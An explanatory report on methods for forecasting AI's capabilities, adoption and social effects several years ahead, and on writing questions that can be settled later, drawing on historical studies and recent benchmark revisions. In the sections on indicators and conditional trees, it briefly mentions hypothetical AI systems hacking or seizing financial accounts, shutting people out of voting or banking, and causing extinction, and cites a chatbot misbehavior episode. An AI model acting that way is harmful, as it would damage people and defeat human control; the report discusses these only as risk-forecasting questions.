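# Forecasting AI and Society Several Years Ahead, and Checking the Forecasts Afterwards

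## What a multi-year forecast is and where the methods came from

A multi-year forecast is a claim about what some part of the world will be like two to ten years from now, specific enough that someone can check it when the date comes. Governments forecast population and energy demand this way, and companies forecast their markets. In recent years many people have tried to forecast how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become, how widely firms will use them, and what will happen to jobs. The forecast range is the time from the day of the forecast to the day someone can check it.

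The technical literature often defines the subject more narrowly. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting when a machine, material or process will appear, what it will be able to do and how fast it will spread. That definition leaves out the technology's effects on people, which are usually the reason for wanting a forecast. Some writers also use "prediction" for naming a single future and "forecasting" for mapping several possible ones. Gordon and Helmer made this distinction in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), written for RAND, a research organization whose early work was advising the US Air Force. The choice of word matters little if the forecaster states how confident they are.

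### Plans, hopes and warnings

A plan states what somebody intends to do, but it is easily mistaken for a forecast when the forecasters are the people doing the work. Gordon and Helmer questioned six panels of experts, and the panel on space travel agreed remarkably closely about the next fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the space specialists expected to keep. An AI company's release schedule is similarly useful as evidence of the company's intentions.

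It is harder to detect when forecasters' hopes have influenced their forecasts. The panel on automation rated ten remedies for unemployment on how desirable they were and how likely governments were to adopt them, and the more desirable remedies were generally rated more likely. Creating new kinds of jobs scored high on desirability and fairly high on probability, while laws to protect household and service jobs from automation came last on both. This may be because governments tend to adopt good ideas, or because the respondents' wishes influenced their probability estimates. We cannot tell from the averages which explanation is right.

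People who issue a warning hope it won't come true. Fred Iklé, a social scientist who took part in the discussions printed in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), gave the example of predicting a population explosion and then working to prevent it. If the work succeeds, the record shows a mistaken forecast. The obvious remedy is to say that the event will happen *unless* we act, but people tend to drop such conditions when they repeat a forecast. At the same meetings, Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 projection that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The forecaster had said that this held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. Readers ignored that condition, and by 1965 the country had 190 million people.

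### Five forms, from one study

Gordon and Helmer's study is a convenient specimen, because its 82 respondents produced examples of all the main forms of forecast.

The simplest forecast is a point estimate, a single value for a single date. For example, the population panel's median forecast was a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984. Anyone can read and check such a figure, but readers can't tell from it how surprising a result of 4.7 billion would be.

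A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline. In January 1964, the panel on war's median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10%. One outcome cannot show that 10% was right, because someone who had said 1% or 30% would also have thought ten years without a major war the most likely outcome. Only a large set of such forecasts can show whether events the forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

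For inventions, the natural question is when they will happen, and a full answer is a probability distribution over dates. The science panel received a list of 49 possible breakthroughs, and each member spread their probability for each one across a series of periods running from the late 1960s to beyond 2013. Gordon and Helmer used each answer to work out the year by which that person thought the odds were even. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of those years was 1975. A quarter of the panel had a year before 1972, and a quarter had one after 1988. The range from 1972 to 1988 measures how much the panelists disagreed, not how uncertain they were. If sixteen experts had all been deeply unsure but had the same even-odds year of 1975, there would have been no spread at all.

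A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else does. The war panel estimated how far the risk of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures that each member favored. The panel's median probability for the ten-year period fell by 75%, but when Gordon and Helmer compared each member's second answer with the same member's first, the median reduction was only 25%. The smaller figure is the better guide to what the respondents thought policy could do, because it is based on the change in each member's own estimate.

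Conditional forecasts are the form that officials can use most directly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare 20% whether their own choices would change it. The drawback is that conditional forecasts are hard to check. If the condition never occurs, the forecast can't be tested, and even if it does, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Iklé compared this to buying a car, where the person who picks the Chrysler never learns for sure how they would have fared with the Ford.

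The last form is the scenario, a connected account of how events might unfold. Gordon and Helmer closed their results with a sketch called "The World of 1984", which had a permanent base on the Moon, automatic translation between languages and wide use of drugs to alter personality. They assembled it from the panels' separate medians, which makes the whole picture much less likely than it looks. If ten independent developments each have an even chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about one in a thousand. The sketch also describes a single moment, whereas Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation in question, and states firmly that analysts do not use scenarios to predict. On that view, analysts write scenarios to force themselves to deal with details they could skip in an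 abstract argument. Other authors do intend their scenarios as forecasts, so a reader has to find out which kind a scenario is before grading it.

### Why two to ten years is a range of its own

Gordon and Helmer thought that extending recent trends, with some help from judgment, would "usually provide fairly reliable results" five to ten years ahead. Beyond ten years, they expected forecasts to depend mainly on intuition. Twenty-one years later, Pierre Wack, who had run the planning group that studied the business environment at Royal Dutch/Shell, trusted forecasts much less. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), he grants that they are reasonably accurate more often than not, but considers this dangerous because methods that work while the world stays the same fail when it changes. His evidence includes a large oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. By 1984, actual demand was far outside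 the company's range. He also cites a review of leading American economic forecasters, who did well for more than half of the period since 1970 but were badly wrong four times. In the summer of 1981, their median forecast for the following year was 2.1% growth, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

Both views can be right. A trend rule that holds in most years will have a fairly low average error even if it misses the year that mattered, so average error alone is not enough to judge a method.

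Forecasts several years ahead are also hard to learn from. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, mainly use questions that resolve within about a year. Forecasters find out quickly how they did, and organizers soon have enough results to separate skill from luck. Someone who answers only five-year questions waits five years for a first result, and by then their method may be out of date. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

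People who forecast decades ahead may not live to be held to account. Herman Kahn, the best known of those who made forecasts about the year 2000, had died by 1985. Someone who forecasts seven years ahead will usually still be working when the date arrives, and able to explain what went wrong.

Forecasters also can't limit themselves to questions that settle quickly. Shell's 1965 planning system looked six years ahead, which the company soon found too short for the lead times of its own projects. Iklé distinguished "guiding predictions" from guessing games, where the subject hardly matters but players must be able to verify the answer. When a prediction is meant to guide decisions, the choice of subject is very important, and verification is useful but not essential. A multi-year forecast of AI has to address a subject that matters and also be verifiable, and much of the skill in making one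 is in balancing these two requirements.

Some would drop the second demand. The National Research Council holds that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, whether or not it was accurate. This is a good aim, but it is hard to test because, as with Iklé's car, nobody observes the decisions people would have made without the forecast. An outsider can check only the forecast's accuracy. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* makes a related suggestion, which is to judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that standard, a wide range of dates is not a failure if the evidence does not support a narrower one.

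### Where the methods came from

According to the National Research Council, modern technology forecasting arguably began with *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The survey relied on the committee's judgment, but a forceful committee member can sway the rest, and members tend to go along with the prevailing view. RAND developed the Delphi method to address these problems. Experts fill in successive questionnaires without meeting and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Gordon and Helmer used the method in their 1964 study because they found almost no tested techniques for looking ten to fifty years ahead. They did not claim that the results were reliable, and they were right not to, since 42 of their 82 respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The sociologist Daniel Bell recalled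 that everybody ridiculed Helmer when he first proposed long-range forecasting.

The ridicule did not last. By 1967 Time's *The Futurists* was describing the field to a general audience. It listed four methods: extrapolation, computer models of industries or nations, Kahn's scenario writing and RAND's Delphi. In 2010 the National Research Council still sorted the methods into much the same four families.

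Kahn, a military strategist who had worked at RAND, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967, and a long extract in Daedalus describes their method. They began with a "surprise-free" projection, which continues long-run trends and leaves out wars, depressions and revolutions. They also allowed for theory and current knowledge, so their surprise-free figure for world population in 2000 was 6.4 billion, compared with 7.2 billion from plain extrapolation. They then built a detailed "Standard World" and eight variations on it, some more integrated, some more inward-looking and some in greater disarray.

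They acknowledged that their starting point was weak. They noted that a similar exercise in 1900 or 1933 would probably have missed events including both world wars and the Great Depression, and concluded that thirty-three years without surprises would itself be very surprising. The projection was meant to give people something to compare and disagree with. Muehlhauser (2017), who studied the track record of long-range forecasting for a philanthropic funder, used the book as his first published case.

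Business took up scenarios through Shell, and the account here comes from Wack, who ran the exercise. His first attempt, in France, combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalize its oil market, into four scenarios that managers could not use. He came to think that the useful step was to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. His example is heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, which makes a flood downstream certain days before it arrives. Shell tried scenario planning in 1971 and recommended it across the group in 1973. The *Harvard Business Review*, introducing Wack's article, credited the method with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, "if not the timing". All four scenarios in the 1971 set had the oil-producing governments raising their take in 1975, two years after the crisis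 began.

Few of these early forecasters kept systematic records of their accuracy. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from experts on politics and economics and comparing them with events. From 2011 he helped lead a team in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The term *superforecaster* came from these tournaments and refers to a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. This skill may not carry over to longer-range forecasts.

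Tetlock's work also routinely started from the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. The base rate can depend heavily on which past cases the forecaster chooses, as the war panel's 10% shows. Two world wars began between 1900 and 1963, and at that rate the chance of another in any ten years is roughly one in four. If the panel started from that figure, it must have believed that something had changed. Counting from 1815 instead gives a chance of about one in eight, close to the panel's own figure.

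In surveys, AI researchers estimate when AI will reach particular milestones. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey available to them, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from one year before. The median for the full automation of labor, which sounds like nearly the same target, was 2116, 69 years later. (Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' text, which the staff then checked and revised, so it is better as a guide to the field than as independent evidence.) In the 2020s, researchers have also set up standing panels, which question experts repeatedly to track changes in their views. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from one such panel, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025. The decade has also brought detailed scenarios such as *AI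 2027*, a year-by-year narrative.

AI forecasters have measures that their predecessors mostly lacked. Many of these are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel had something close to one. It had to date the arrival of a machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests, where understanding the test meant only being able to answer questions printed in English. Benchmarks let forecasters measure progress in numbers, but Sarma and colleagues note that the leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best scores come so near the maximum that the test no longer separates one model from another. A benchmark can therefore easily saturate before a five-year forecast comes due.

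One response is to measure the length of the tasks. The research organization METR estimates a model's *task horizon* (METR calls it "time horizon"), which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, had a 50% task horizon of nearly five hours. This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long, regardless of how long the model itself ran. Newer models have since well exceeded that figure.

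This report follows the order in which a forecast is made. The forecaster chooses what to forecast and writes each question so that a stranger could settle it years later. They then study trends, and build a model where a trend alone is not enough. Next they gather other people's judgments and combine them, and a few forecasters also write the result as a scenario. As the forecast dates arrive, someone has to score the probabilities, grade the scenario and revise it. The report ends with the track record of forecasts, first for technology in general and then for AI since 2021.

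## Choosing what to forecast

A forecast meant to guide a decision should start from that decision. Suppose a labor ministry has to decide whether to expand its retraining programs in case AI displaces many workers. Building such programs takes years of legislative and administrative work, as Sarma and colleagues note, so the forecast needs to look at least that far ahead. It should estimate how many people will lose their jobs, in which occupations and how suddenly. A forecast of when AI will prove some famous conjecture would not help the ministry, because no answer would by itself change the retraining budget.

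One way to test whether a quantity is worth forecasting is to ask whether its highest and lowest plausible values would lead to different choices. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's very large data centers will have between 62 and 108 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The difference matters a great deal to someone planning a power grid. A labor ministry would probably do the same thing in either case, so it doesn't need to forecast data center capacity.

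The ministry can't observe the job losses of 2032, but it can work out what would have to happen first. AI models would have to become able to do the work, firms would have to buy them and reorganize around them, and hiring would probably slow before layoffs began. Each step suggests a forecast that people can check sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works backward from Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI to what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely. The author put the chance of it coming true at about 6%, and regretted that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions, because without them outsiders have little to check until the deadline.

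### Six layers and their indicators

A general forecast of AI and society has to cover everything from computing power to social consequences. For each layer, it should preferably predict at least one number that somebody publishes regularly.

The inputs are computing power, money and electricity. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to the research organization Epoch AI, which tracks it. Spending is harder to measure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts to forecast private AI investment as reported by the website Our World in Data, which put it at $130 billion worldwide in 2024. That series may leave out companies' internal research and the building of data centers. Sarma and colleagues report that four technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year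 in AI infrastructure, so even an accurate forecast of the series could leave out most of the spending.

To forecast AI capabilities, a forecaster can use METR's task horizons or FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Forecasters should pick more than one measure because benchmarks saturate quickly. Task horizons have no fixed maximum, but they become harder to measure as models improve.

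The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. A firm with one accountant who uses it and a firm that has rebuilt its whole operation around it can both truthfully answer yes, so it helps to measure intensity as well. Murphy and colleagues used the share of American work hours in which people get help from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Their baseline for November 2024 was 4.1%, the midpoint of an estimate that ran from 1.6% to 6.6%.

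The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures on productivity and employment, but everything else in the economy affects these as well as AI. A narrower measure may show an effect of AI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with a year or less of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. AI may be part of the reason, though some of the institute's forecasters pointed to wider economic conditions instead.

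The Pew Research Center polls Americans on how they feel about AI, and Stanford University's AI Index counts laws about it. The count gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a ban, so it is usually better to forecast whether a particular law will be in force by a particular date.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from accidents and misuse. It depends heavily on news coverage, so its count can rise just because journalists pay more attention. Forecasters can instead define a serious event by its size. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question that resolves positively if an AI system does something like hacking or taking control of financial accounts, and developers then have to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of more than $5 million.

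### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from invention to social effect into three stages. *Capability existence* is the first time any AI system can do something, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

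Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when AI will be able to do the work and the second when it will affect employment.

The forecasts people made for 2025 show why each stage needs its own forecast. A forecaster writing at Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, registered predictions in December 2024 that turned out to be somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports the same two errors among respondents to a survey about 2025. They expected the best score on a coding benchmark to reach 88%, but it reached 81%. The leading AI companies'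 combined revenue was about twice what they had predicted. Cutting the revenue forecasts because benchmark scores were disappointing would have made them less accurate.

People can also agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean, and a forecast of the scores won't settle that disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect rapid benchmark gains and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it.

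### How long the lag will be

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The standard precedent is electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. On this view, more capable models remove few of the obstacles to adoption. Sarma and colleagues summarize these obstacles: regulators have to approve products, firms have to reorganize, someone has to accept liability, and workers may resist.

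People who expect faster diffusion reply that developers can distribute software almost instantly, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. They put more weight on what future systems could do. An AI system that learned on the job, as a new employee does, could fit into an existing firm without the firm having to change first, and might even help with any reorganization. Competition between firms and between countries would also push them to adopt AI.

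The two precedents measure different things. ChatGPT's 100 million counts people who tried a product, while the decades for electricity are the time it took for a whole sector to become more productive. The share of work hours that AI assists with lies somewhere in between. The median expert whom Murphy and colleagues surveyed expected it to rise from about 4% in late 2024 to 18% by 2030, doubling roughly every three years. If that rate held, which it may well not, AI would assist with half of all work hours by about 2035. This would be much faster than electricity, but still slow enough that capability could be years ahead of use.

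Evidence up to early 2026 shows rapid uptake of AI with little visible effect on the economy as a whole. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than AI 2027 had predicted. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that use of its coding tool had grown more than tenfold in three months. Yet in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues found no effect in aggregate economic statistics, and they cite Danish research that found minimal effects on the labor market through early 2024. They also describe a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The METR trial gives reason to doubt such estimates, but its tools date from early 2025, so it is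 weak evidence about newer ones.

Slow diffusion would produce these results, but so would the early part of a fast transformation, since firms have to invest in training and reorganization before their productivity rises. It would be more informative to record when a model first does a certain kind of work reliably, and how long it then takes for a tenth of the firms in that trade to use AI for it. If capable AI speeds up its own adoption, that interval should shrink as models improve. Until there is such a record, it is safer to forecast deployment from data on deployment than to add a fixed number of years to a capability forecast.

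### What two existing forecasts cover

Two of the most detailed sets of AI forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts every month, and the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project graded the scenario's forecasts of 15 quantities for 2025. The table lists the quantities discussed in that grading alongside the headline forecasts from LEAP's first four surveys.

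| Layer | LEAP, headline forecasts | AI 2027, graded quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | AI's share of US electricity, private investment, data-center capacity | Seven quantities about computing power |
| Capabilities | Mathematics and coding benchmarks, help in solving a Millennium Prize Problem | A coding benchmark, task horizon, speed-up of AI research |
| Use | Work hours, driverless ride-hailing trips, daily companionship | Revenue of the leading company |
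| Economic effects | Sales of AI-discovered drugs, entry-level hiring, company value per employee | Valuation of the leading company |
| Laws and public opinion | None | None |
| Accidents and misuse | None | None |

So many of AI 2027's quantities concern computing power that AI Futures Project averaged them by category when it computed the overall grade. The group considers computing power less central than other areas because most of its uncertainty is about what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce. LEAP has much more on how people use AI and what happens to the economy.

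Both cover laws and accidents only briefly, though these could upset the forecasts in every other row. AI 2027 does describe misbehaving AI in words. It predicted that in late 2025, incidents as extreme as some from 2023 and 2024 would no longer occur unless users had deliberately prompted them. In the later "MechaHitler" episode, a chatbot's behavior was partly its own and partly due to users' prompts, and AI Futures Project could not say how much the episode should count. A forecaster looking for ideas for the missing rows could start with *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list with headings for regulation, militarization and general warning signs.

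### Conditional trees

Some decisions depend on beliefs about the distant future that nobody can check before the decision is made. Conditional forecasts can link such a belief to events that people can check sooner. Forecasters could ask about many such events, so McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute devised conditional trees to find the most useful ones.

In their example, learning that someone has been vaccinated halves your estimate of the chance that they will be infected, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. An estimate of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%. Each event is a branching point in the tree, and the outcome of interest is at the end.

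The study was about whether AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After estimating the chance of extinction, each person named earlier events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate, then gave the estimate they would hold if each event happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with checkable answers. After a quick screening, they asked eight superforecasters and, separately, 11 experts for more careful estimates on a smaller set of questions.

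They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much the answer would change a person's belief on average, before they know what the answer is. If U is the distant outcome and c the earlier event, a consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

P(U) = P(c) × P(U if c) + P(not c) × P(U if not c).

So a very unlikely event can't be worth much, however shocking it would be, because it probably won't happen, and its not happening would barely change your estimate of U. Suppose you give U a 10% chance, and an event with even odds would move you to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. By the information-theoretic measure that McCaslin and colleagues adopted, learning whether it happened would remove about 4.5% of your uncertainty on average. An event with a 1% chance that would move you to 50% if it happened would remove only about 1.6%.

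Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The top question for both groups was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting, their bank accounts or the internet. If that happened, the superforecasters would on average consider extinction 13 times as likely, and the experts about twice as likely.

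The ninefold advantage probably overstates how well the method works. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had picked the popular ones for how much they reveal about extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, and one person's strong opinion did much to raise the top question's rating. The ratings also record how people expect to change their minds, and the researchers can't start checking whether they do until the questions resolve in 2030.

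The approach is still useful to someone who can't conduct two dozen interviews. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes borrowing another person's tree and filling in your own probabilities, which is easier than starting from nothing. Consulting people who disagree also helps, because indicators chosen by one side may not change the other side's views, whatever happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI mostly wanted to know about research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), while skeptics wanted to see demonstrations of harm.

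An event can be informative about a risk without causing it. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask for causal links, and an alarming incident might raise someone's estimate of the danger only because it reveals how dangerous AI already was. It could also frighten governments into acting and so make extinction less likely, as a reader objected when the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that in another of its studies the worried group did expect lower risk after incidents that killed many people. An official who wants to know what a policy would achieve has to ask instead for forecasts of the outcome with the policy and without it.

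### Triggers

A trigger is a value of an indicator at which someone has agreed to act or reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI largely automates more than half of AI research. METR measures something close to the first, though tests that long are hard to run. Checking the second requires data that AI companies mostly keep private. Even a high share of automated research might not mean faster progress, because companies may need more automation just to keep up their current pace.

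The right trigger depends on the stage at which harm begins. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security officials should watch capabilities. A labor ministry can usually wait for changes in hiring and wages before paying out support, but it has to build the support programs earlier. Suppose the share of work hours involving AI doubles every three years and the programs take three years to set up. If the ministry wants them ready when the share reaches 36%, it has to begin at 18%.

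Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without dramatic changes in government policy, and it is hard to know in advance which threshold will matter or what the right response will be. However, leading AI companies have adopted safety frameworks that tie stronger precautions to specific dangerous capabilities, so fixed responses are possible where the danger is narrow and the precaution is clear. For broader indicators, a good compromise is to have the trigger start a review, with a named person in charge and a deadline, without fixing the response in advance.

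## Writing questions that can still be settled years later

The person who decides in 2030 whether a forecast made today came true may never have met the forecaster. They need *resolution criteria*, a written rule specifying what evidence to use, from which source and on what date. A writer can turn most vague claims about AI into questions with such a rule, but usually has to give up part of the claim's meaning.

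### From a claim to a question

The claim "AI will do most office work by 2030" could mean that AI will be able to do the work or that it will actually be doing it. The labor ministry cares about jobs, so the writer might choose the second meaning.

Nobody publishes the share of office work that AI does, so the writer needs a substitute. The share of work hours in which people get help from generative AI looks close, but it counts an hour with only a little help as a full hour, and it misses work that AI does without a person. Employment matches the claim's wording less well, but it is closer to the ministry's concern. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment in office and administrative support occupations, though that group leaves out accountants and managers, whom the claim probably included.

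"Most" suggests more than half, so the number of these jobs would have to fall below half its 2024 level. This is a strict reading, because AI could do most of the work while firms kept their staff for other duties. The ministry would learn more if the writer also asked about falls of 10% and 25%.

"By 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Using the average for 2030 removes the ambiguity, but the figure comes out only in the following year, so the question needs a later date for the decision. The writer then adds a fallback source and a judge. The finished question might read:

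> Will the average number of people employed in office and administrative support occupations in the United States in 2030 be less than half the 2024 average? The judge uses the first annual figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes from its household survey. If the Bureau has changed which jobs belong to this group, the judge applies the 2024 list as closely as the published data allow. If there is no figure for 2030 by the end of 2031, the judge uses the Bureau's survey of employers instead. If that has no 2030 figure either, [named economist], or [named substitute], publishes an estimate with reasons by June 2032. Where the wording is unclear, the judge should ask whether most American clerical jobs have disappeared.

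Both surveys depend on the same government, so one budget crisis could stop both, and the judge would then have to decide the answer. The question doesn't specify a cause, so it would resolve "yes" even if firms moved half of these jobs abroad. Adding "because of AI" would force the judge to settle a dispute among economists, so it is better to ask about AI use separately.

The last sentence of the criteria gives the judge some discretion, so forecasters have to guess how the judge will use it. But purely literal criteria encourage people to exploit the gap between the wording and the intention. The blog Astral Codex Ten complains that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

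### How often questions fail

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took the same steps on a large scale. Their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles, and added precise criteria to each. Other agents then checked whether each question was worth asking, whether it was ambiguous and whether an automated system could settle it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

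These questions were due to resolve within about three months. An expert forecaster then checked 100 of them by hand and found three that nobody could settle. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the sources allowed by the criteria did not publish the required data for the other two. A question writer can usually catch the second problem in a few minutes by looking up the current value in the named source.

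Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for their own questions, but only 100 were checked, so the true rate could be from 1% to 8%. A question that stays open for five years has about twenty times as long to go wrong as one that stays open for three months.

### How measures change while a question waits

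Suppose someone asked in 2025 whether any AI model would score above 80% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, by the end of 2027. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. On June 12 it released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

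In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. If those errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the original version. The question could then have resolved "no" on the original version and "yes" on the corrected one. Naming the original version, which is still available, would have avoided a dispute, but the result would have been a poor measure of mathematical ability. A better clause would allow corrected versions of the same problem set but exclude new sets of harder or easier problems.

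A benchmark's main users can also stop reporting scores on it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests to check each solution. OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected working code.

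That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct code might not have scored much above 84%. Yet OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. This could make scores too high, and nobody can confidently adjust a score for both faults.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation. A question with SWE-bench Pro as its only fallback would have lost both its sources.

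Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified independently, so a writer could have named its scores as the fallback. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems, and it substantially upgraded its testing setup in February 2026. Its score for a model may therefore differ from the developer's, so the criteria have to state whose score counts. They should also describe the underlying ability in plain words, such as fixing most reported bugs in large software projects without help, so that the judge knows what to look for if every named benchmark fails.

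METR revised its task horizons because of a mistake in the calculation. It reads each model's horizon off a curve fitted to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. Until March 3, 2026, the fitting procedure included an extra term that made the curves slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the term lowered the 50% task horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. A model first reported at ten hours could have dropped to eight, which would reverse the answer to a question about whether its horizon exceeded nine hours.

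The criteria could have fixed this by specifying either the first value METR published or the value on its website on a stated day. Using the first published value gives a quick and final answer. The value on a stated day is better for comparing the result with a trend, since METR recalculates the earlier points too.

Neither clause helps if the threshold is more precise than the measurement. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent 50% task horizons by up to 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate falls from about 12 hours to just over seven if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. There is therefore little point in asking separate questions about ten and twelve hours, but ten and forty hours are far enough apart to be informative.

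The tasks also change. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). People had attempted only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also doesn't promise to measure every important model. Someone who asks whether METR will report a 100-hour time horizon by 2028 could therefore get a "no" because METR couldn't measure one. The question's criteria should separate "measured and below the threshold" from "not measured", and send the second case to a judge.

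From September 2023 to October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms in a survey whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, which added uses such as marketing and administration, but kept the survey's name. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. A forecaster who had said the share was unlikely to reach 15% by the end of 2025 would have been marked wrong because the wording changed.

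The question lacks a clause that adjusts the threshold by the size of the jump. The new wording multiplied the figure by about 1.7, so a threshold of 15% would become roughly 25%. The adjustment is approximate, since the ratio may drift as firms find new uses, but it is much fairer than ignoring the change.

A ratio used to convert between answers to two survey questions has to come from the same survey. In European data, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it for production. St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to a US production figure of about 7% in early 2025 and projected that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. When American firms were later asked about use for any purpose, half that share reported it.

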